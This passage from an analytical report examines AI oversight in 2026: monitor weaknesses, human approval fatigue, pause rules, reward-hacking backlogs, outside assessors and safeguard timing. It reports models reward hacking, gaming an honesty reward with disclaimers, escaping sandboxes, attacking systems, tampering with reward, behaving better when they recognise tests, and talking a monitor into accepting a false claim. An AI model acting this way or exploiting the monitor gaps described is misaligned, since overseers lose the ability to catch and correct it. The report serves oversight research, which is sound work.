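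Developers can themselves make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop writing it without changing what it does. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found in the spring of 2026 that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards against it.

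Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The developers' own measurements now support this for monitors that rely on written reasoning. Monitors that check only actions and network traffic don't have this weakness, but they can miss harm that only the reasoning reveals, as Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would have done with the research model.

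Davies and Bearman want developers to publish how well their monitors perform when shown only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or both, including on cases where the reasoning is biased. They also want outsiders to have access to the unedited chains of thought so that others can repeat the tests. Each of the five measures they propose appears in at least one of the three developers' publications, but no developer reports all five. Publication has not so far prevented the decline in monitorability. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less monitorable, was heavily criticized for it, and released the model anyway.

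## Do people act well on the alarms they receive?

A monitor's flag prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions and people respond correctly to half of those flags, they can stop at most 45 percent of the harmful actions. A monitor that flagged 99 percent would raise this limit to just under 50 percent. If people instead responded correctly to three-quarters of the first monitor's flags, the limit would rise to about 68 percent.

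Some people approve an agent's actions before it takes them, and others respond to alerts about what it is doing or has done. Three well-known weaknesses affect both jobs. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when it is wrong, by following its bad advice or overlooking a problem it failed to report. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention when someone watches for a rare signal. Alert fatigue sets in when so many alarms turn out to be harmless that people stop examining them.

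### Approving commands by habit

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because approving 97 percent may be right if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, but people can reject a plan just because they want something else built, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

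A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people stop it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode's classifier would have blocked the same commands.

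| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. If both had checked every command, they would have blocked 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers stopped about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

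Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not report how it timed the dangerous command, so part of this drop could come from differences between people with short and long sessions.

The drop resembles a classic finding about vigilance, although the situation of Anthropic's testers was closer to alert fatigue. Between 1948 and 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report its rare double steps. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts that their detection rate fell within the first half hour and stayed low. Mackworth's observers had almost nothing to do, whereas Anthropic's testers had to answer one request after another.

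The same blog post uses the Therac-25 accidents to illustrate alert fatigue. Software faults paused this radiation therapy machine so often that its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died. Software errors were the underlying cause, but the operators' habit removed a chance to notice that something was wrong.

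Anthropic's test may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It was about to make auto mode the default, and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes.

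Data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

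Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or turned off requests about commands. Without auto mode, these users would often run the software with no check at all.

### Trusting the agent's judgment

Skitka and colleagues measured automation bias in a flight simulation in 1999. Some participants had an automated aid that alerted them to problems but occasionally failed to flag one, and others worked without it. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, participants with the aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3 percent. The problems were therefore easy to find for anyone looking, and the aid had apparently led people to look less.

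A good monitor could have the same effect on staff who take the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong.

People also adopt an agent's opinions without realizing how much it has influenced them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a program with the help of an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent favored, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

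In four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent's preference had a weaker effect on their final recommendations, shifting them by 17 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering late gives less protection against picking a convenient analysis afterwards, but that is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on the four decisions.

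Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial shows how strongly an agent can influence experts, but it doesn't measure how often they overlook harm. That influence matters for people who respond to alarms, because they may have to judge a flag by reading the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation, and a person who reads the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

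### Less approval, more interruption

Experience changes how people supervise agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), summarized in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, analyzed more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As people used the agents for longer, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, or people may have learned to give them better instructions.

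Anthropic's data on Claude Code users are harder to explain by declining attention alone. The Decoder reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

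Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. It adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to suit them as they got to know it.

Whether the new method is worse depends on the kind of harm. If a single command permanently deletes something, an interruption comes too late. An approval request gives the user a chance to prevent the deletion, even if the testers rarely took it. But if harm builds up over many steps, someone who follows the whole run may notice a pattern that no single request would reveal, so more interruptions and fewer approvals could be an improvement.

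However, the interruption rate does not show why people interrupted. Many interruptions probably correct a design choice or add a missing detail. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested only approvals. Repeating it with people who watch an agent and interrupt it would show which method catches more of the planted commands.

Users also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and this is getting harder as people run more agents at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour of employee time. Reading everything the agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their work week. The interruption figures date from February or earlier, so people with six agents may no longer be able to watch as closely as users did then.

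*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes the strain on employees who supervise the agents. The agents spend about 80 percent of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. One engineer compared supervising them to looking after small children, who make as much fuss over a trivial request as over a real injury.

An agent can't do harm while it waits for permission, so the delay is partly a safeguard. But the delay also gives people a reason to answer quickly. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. If it isn't, employees could let the agents wait longer and examine each request more carefully.

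### Does supervising agents erode the skills it requires?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they rely on them. A supervisor needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying work. People maintain these abilities by doing the work that agents take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Operators get less practice as a system becomes more capable, but they still have to take over in the rare, difficult cases it can't handle.

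They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads well, training could favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor even less careful. This would be a form of reward hacking, because the agents would be earning high scores by exploiting their reviewers.

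The argument comes from a position paper that reports no experiment, and evidence about agents supports some parts of it more than others. The best-supported part is the claim that people's attention lapses. Anthropic's data support it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

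The evidence that skills decline comes mostly from older automation and other uses of AI. For example, the paper cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during the task does not establish a lasting loss of skill. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and testing directly whether skills decline would require researchers to follow people who supervise agents and regularly measure how well they do the work alone.

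Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the plan is still unfolding. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent. The paper's point that agents are changing quickly is more convincing, because habits that work with one model may fail with its successor.

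In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists testing whether agents such as Claude Code could do ordinary laboratory tasks properly. One agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

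Passi and Singh also describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, so a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 29 minutes to read them.

They conclude that people can intervene in time only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Without these, a person may have a pause button but not know when to press it. That person can easily be blamed for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

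The fieldwork shows that even experts can find it hard to judge an agent's work. But the team faced no emergency and reviewed runs after they had ended, so the fieldwork offers little direct evidence about how people respond to urgent alarms. It also doesn't independently confirm the conclusions of Mitchell and colleagues, since Passi worked on both publications.

One of the lab's methods could make live supervision easier. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot of their positions should show two lines rising and falling in opposite directions. The lead researcher can check this at a glance, without reading everything the agent did. A few well-chosen signs of trouble are much more useful to a supervisor than a complete log that nobody has time to read, although the plot can still look normal when an error shifts every label by one video frame.

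### Fewer requests and clearer authority

If people stop examining requests because there are too many, asking less often is the obvious remedy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring approval only for actions that need human judgment and letting people review related actions together. Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only before such actions, a run of 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. This works only if the software can identify irreversible actions, and some reversible actions also need approval.

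When people are asked less often because software handles nearly everything, they may come to rely on it, as the participants in the flight simulation did, and overlook the errors it misses. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether supervisors catch them. A supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. The share of planted errors caught would also give companies a direct measure of how well people supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how well agents' actions are overseen, and this share would be a useful part of such reporting.

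Better requests don't help with alerts that arrive after an agent has started. The evidence on how people handle those alerts comes mostly from a few incidents. The UK AI Security Institute ended every run within an hour of its alert in July 2026, while OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. The alerts themselves may partly explain the difference. The Institute's alert was about data leaving a test machine through a network that hides its destination, which is harder to explain innocently than the network scan during a hacking test that OpenAI's staff were alerted to.

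People who receive an ambiguous alert also need to know what they are allowed to do. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a review. OpenAI has promised rules on who can stop and restart a run, which will also cover isolating systems and notifying those affected. It is also developing a severity scale that sets out which kinds of behavior people must report to more senior staff or other teams and how the company responds to each.

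### A default of stopping

OpenAI's rules after the July attack go further and change what happens when people are unsure. Its chain-of-thought monitors now feed a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as when a critical security boundary is violated, page people at any hour, and they can end the experiment.

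OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they are paged about it and cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if the people paged do not respond within a short time, and on tools that would let staff find and halt evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or test.

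Under these rules, staff need proof that an alarm is false before they let a run continue, whereas previously they needed proof of danger before they stopped it. The scan on 27 June was real and came from agents using a server in ways they were not supposed to, so the teams would have struggled to call it a false alarm.

If the notification and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes between the monitor's flag and the order to pause. The table compares that hour with the time available in several incidents. The second row starts with an actual alert, and the others start with the first sign, on the assumption that a monitor flags it immediately.

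| First sign | Harm | Time available | Is an hour enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet on 8 July | They take data from Hugging Face | 3 days 4½ hours | Yes |
| An alert at OpenAI on 19 July | Its agents read the company's secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | Yes, if the shutdown is quick |
| Opus 4.7 finds a real company | It deletes a user account | 28–93 minutes | Perhaps |
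| Opus 4.7 finds a real company | It downloads users' email addresses | 7–25 minutes | No |

Responding as quickly as the rules require would therefore have been fast enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and would have left hours for the shutdown. For harm that takes only minutes, people would have to respond much faster than the rules require, or a blocking monitor would have to stop the action.

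In these rules, the first 30 minutes are only a goal, the pause is only an expectation, and OpenAI described automatic termination in August as something it was still working on. The rules also depend on a low rate of false alarms. A team that received ten pages a night, all of them false, would probably start to dismiss pages after a brief look, and a time limit cannot prevent this. Automatic termination would help when everyone is asleep, but not when someone answers the page and wrongly declares the alarm false.

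Stopping by default is least disruptive for tests, which OpenAI can usually repeat. When customers depend on an agent, every false alarm could interrupt service, and stopping the agent halfway through a database change could itself cause damage. Anthropic uses a narrower default in auto mode, which blocks only the individual action and lets the run continue.

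## Is development moving faster than testing and repair?

OpenAI's 30-minute rules apply to an agent that is already running. Stopping a run doesn't fix a fault in the model itself, such as a habit of cheating learned in training. Developers have to find and repair such a fault before they build more models with the same training methods, and new models now arrive quickly.

On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is an average of one every 12 days. Earlier in the year Google had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, as Fortune reported, or about one every four weeks.

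The number of releases is a crude measure of speed, because a release can be a small model or a light revision. Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, had still not been released in September. The research institute Epoch AI calculates a better measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The institute found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record from 169 to 174 in November, about two months after OpenAI released the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken more than four months. Progress has at least not slowed, though a single record doesn't establish a new trend.

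### How long outside checks take

METR's publication dates can be used to estimate how long its checks of Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2026. For reports with only a month in the title, the table counts from the end of that month, so the true delay may be longer.

| METR's check | Time |
|---|---|
| Search for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring | 3 weeks of work |
| Search for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, with Redwood Research | 3 weeks of work |
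| Review of Anthropic's report of 11 February on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 29 days to publication |
| Review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report | At least 50 days to publication |
| Review of the section on automated research in the same report | At least 66 days to publication |
| Review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report | At least 69 days to publication |
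| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic | 11 weeks of work |

Both three-week searches found new vulnerabilities, so even a short check can be useful. The longer reviews have more trouble keeping up with new models. On 8 May, METR published its review of the February report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

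A delay matters most when outside reviewers disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Anthropic may have heard the objection earlier, since METR was working with its private data, but the public could not have. An early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare, and much of that time had passed before the review was published.

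Tests before release can come too late as well as being too rushed. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

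### Anthropic's backlog in the spring of 2026

A company can also fall behind its own development, as Anthropic did. Its models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers call the task, with its files, tools and scoring rule, an environment. If the scoring rule has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. If the task has no honest solution, only cheating earns a reward.

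Anthropic has built tools to catch this since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it noticed only late in training. By spring 2026, software reviewed all environments before and during training, but the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and faults began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

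Suppose a company builds 1,000 environments a week, software flags 10 percent of them, and people can settle 80 flags a week. The backlog of unsettled flags grows by 20 a week. If the company doubles its production, the software flags 200 environments a week and the backlog grows by 120, six times as fast. Faster software would deliver the flags sooner but wouldn't reduce the backlog, because people could still settle only 80 a week.

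In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Shortly before the freeze, it had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including loopholes, broken tasks and faulty settings. It reinstated them only after repairs, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run.

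Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Alert fatigue may have contributed, though Anthropic does not name it as a cause. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should catch more faults but will also give reviewers more work.

To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment used a far higher concentration of faulty environments than an ordinary training run, so it cannot show how much damage a few leftover faults do. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed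 to its models' break-ins.

An earlier repair went better. In February, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments. By contrast, OpenAI's models kept what they had learned when the company rebuilt its software server in July.

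The February repair sacrificed little training because somebody noticed the problem within days. If nobody had noticed the habits for three months, going back would have meant losing three months of training.

Broader repairs took more staff and time. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. After the July incidents, the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

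OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives a rare measure of how such restrictions affect the computing power used for training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted GPT-6 Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2 percent for other models. The increase offset about 85 percent of the reduction, so the total fell by only about 2 percent.

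Large developers can therefore stop work on one model while they repair it without much disruption. But the restriction barely reduced OpenAI's training as a whole, and the other models also need testing. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after tightening the restrictions.

### AI that does AI research

Testers may soon have even less time, because AI now does part of the work of building new models. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, since the mix changed over those months. Success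 also depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

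Agents can do more work without speeding up progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when models from other companies are included, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

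Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speed-up had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

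If progress has doubled in speed, a review of the same length falls further behind. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the best models gain about three points during an 11-week review. At twice that rate they gain about six, which is more than the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. If each new model also speeds up work on the next, the time available for testing keeps shrinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could slow progress, but METR found no obvious bottleneck.

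The case for a bottleneck rests on simple arithmetic. In a discussion of a post by Kwa on LessWrong, a commenter notes that if half of researchers' time goes to work other than coding, even instant coding could at most double their output. More generally, if AI makes part of the work k times as fast and leaves a share u unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u) ÷ k).

If half the work takes as long as before and the rest is done ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become important bottlenecks.

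### Does AI speed up testing too?

The main reply to this argument is that the same models can test, monitor and repair other models. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. There is some evidence for this. Before GPT-5's release, METR had AI read the model's reasoning, and the AI detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have been impossible by hand. The Rundown AI describes Claude diagnosing a broken software pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and asking an engineer whether to deploy it.

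But the engineer still had to decide, and the formula for research also applies to repairs. Suppose a repair takes 30 days, 24 of them spent waiting for people to make decisions. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the repair still takes 24.6 days. If only six of the 30 days are spent waiting for people, it takes 8.4 days. Anthropic's backlog in the spring looked more like the first case, because software flagged environments faster than people could deal with them.

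AI also helps less with designing tests than with running them, as METR found when it asked models for new evaluations. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, but keeping a run from crashing is a different task from noticing that a model has learned to deceive.

In experiments published in early 2026, METR found that detection depended on how strong the monitor's model was relative to the agent's. A developer can keep up by using its newest model as the monitor, but people have had the least time to find that model's faults.

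More output also means more to check. On 6 October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and many of these proofs came with formal versions, so errors could be found quickly. There is no comparable proof to check when someone claims that a new training method makes a model safer.

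So far, AI appears to have sped up the search for faults more than the decisions about them. This evidence on safety consists mostly of individual cases and has no figure comparable to METR's for capabilities. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. On the same day, its chief scientist, who wants the industry to slow down, said that no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of making models reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

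### Why tests age quickly

Even a good test stops being useful once models do too well on it, at which point researchers call it saturated. Some safety tests are meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, and they can no longer show this when the model scores near the top. A LessWrong post by wunan cites an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, in which the company acknowledged that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The post argues that these tests therefore did little to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

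Harder tests take longer to build, because METR needs people to do each task by hand. Frontier models can already finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, then in a year the longest tasks they could finish would take a person about 400 hours, or ten work weeks. In the time a person spent doing one such task, that length would grow by more than half. Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities as "harder to measure" in the title of their November report.

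Models can also recognize a test and change their behavior, which can make them look safer than they are. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model recognized it was being evaluated (recounted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of certain real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers measure a rate of 2 percent. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real situations but recognizes 95 percent of tests, they measure 0.5 percent and may conclude that the new model is four times as safe.

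Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but the next model may recognize those as tests too. They can also examine what models did during training and in the company's daily work, where a model is less likely to treat a task as a test. Outsiders need access to the company's internal records to do this.

### Outside assessors move in

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The six METR staff have company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can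 require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training and internal use as well as in tests, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will also study whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

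OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says assessors also need expertise and repeatable tests.

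Outside assessors who work inside a company should find faults sooner, since they don't have to wait for a finished model or a published report. But they still need time to investigate. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in about mid-March 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so it may well release another model before Apollo has finished.

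## Which safeguards depend on someone noticing in time?

Outside assessors, monitors and on-call staff help only if they find a fault while there is still time to act on it. Other safeguards, such as withholding a database password from an agent, work even if nobody notices a fault.

The table sorts the main proposals by this difference.

| Safeguard | Does it work if nobody notices? | What someone has to notice or foresee | How long that may take |
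|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | No | That a proposed action is dangerous | As long as the person likes, because the agent waits |
| Manual shutdown | No | That a running agent is doing harm | Minutes to days, depending on the harm |
| Staged release with later monitoring | No | A fault among the first users | Until the next stage |
| Capability thresholds | No | That a model has become dangerously capable | Until someone uses the model in a dangerous way |
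| Legal duty to oversee | No | That a system is malfunctioning | The law sets no limit |
| Legal duty to report | No | That an incident has happened | No limit for noticing, then 24 hours to 15 days for the report |
| Automatic stops, tripwires, spending and rate limits | Partly | The pattern of harm, in advance | Any time before the run |
| Isolation from networks | Yes | Gaps in the isolation | Any time before the run |
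| Minimal permissions | Yes | Rights the agent doesn't need | Any time before the run |
| Enforced delays | Yes, but they only postpone the action | The pending action | The length of the delay |
| Backups and undo | Yes, but somebody has to restore the data | The loss | Until the backup expires |
| Training against harmful actions | Yes | Faults in the training | Any time before the model is in use |
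| Not running the system | Yes | Nothing | No limit |

The safeguards in the lower rows also need people's attention, but mostly before the agent starts, when an engineer can take three weeks to check a sandbox if necessary. Once it is running, the time people have to catch a problem depends on how fast the agent acts.

### Approval, shutdown and staged release

When an agent needs human approval to act, reviewers have plenty of time but may not pay enough attention. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people could take as long as they wanted and still approved 86 percent of the dangerous ones. Manual shutdown has to happen quickly because the agent keeps running until someone stops it. OpenAI's rule is to pause a run unless staff can rule out danger within 30 minutes, which would be fast enough for some of the 2026 incidents but not for others.

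In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and to more people later if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people an early fault can hurt, but only if somebody notices the fault before the next stage. Rare faults may not appear in the first stage. Anthropic's first search found harmful behavior in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a first stage of 10,000 runs would have only a 35 percent chance of including a harmful run.

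### Capability thresholds

Many developers have a safety framework that names dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without human help, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Someone has to notice that a model has reached the threshold, usually by testing it.

AI models can improve a lot between reports. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a California law described below requires developers to review and update their frameworks every year and to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release or modify a frontier model. Anthropic published general risk reports in February and August 2026. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in the six months between such reports and grows tenfold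 between yearly reviews.

A company can test more often than it reports, so its own staff may notice a problem much sooner than outsiders, who have to wait for the reports and then need time to check them. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July became public 16 weeks after that date.

A developer can allow for such delays by setting its early-warning threshold low. If it needs six months to prepare stronger safeguards, the threshold would have to be about a third of the task length it considers dangerous. This only works if the tests still measure the ability correctly, which is doubtful when models recognize that they are being tested or score near the maximum.

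### Legal duties to oversee AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as hiring and policing, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Under the current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

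Article 14 sets no time limit for oversight, though a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if it always comes too late.

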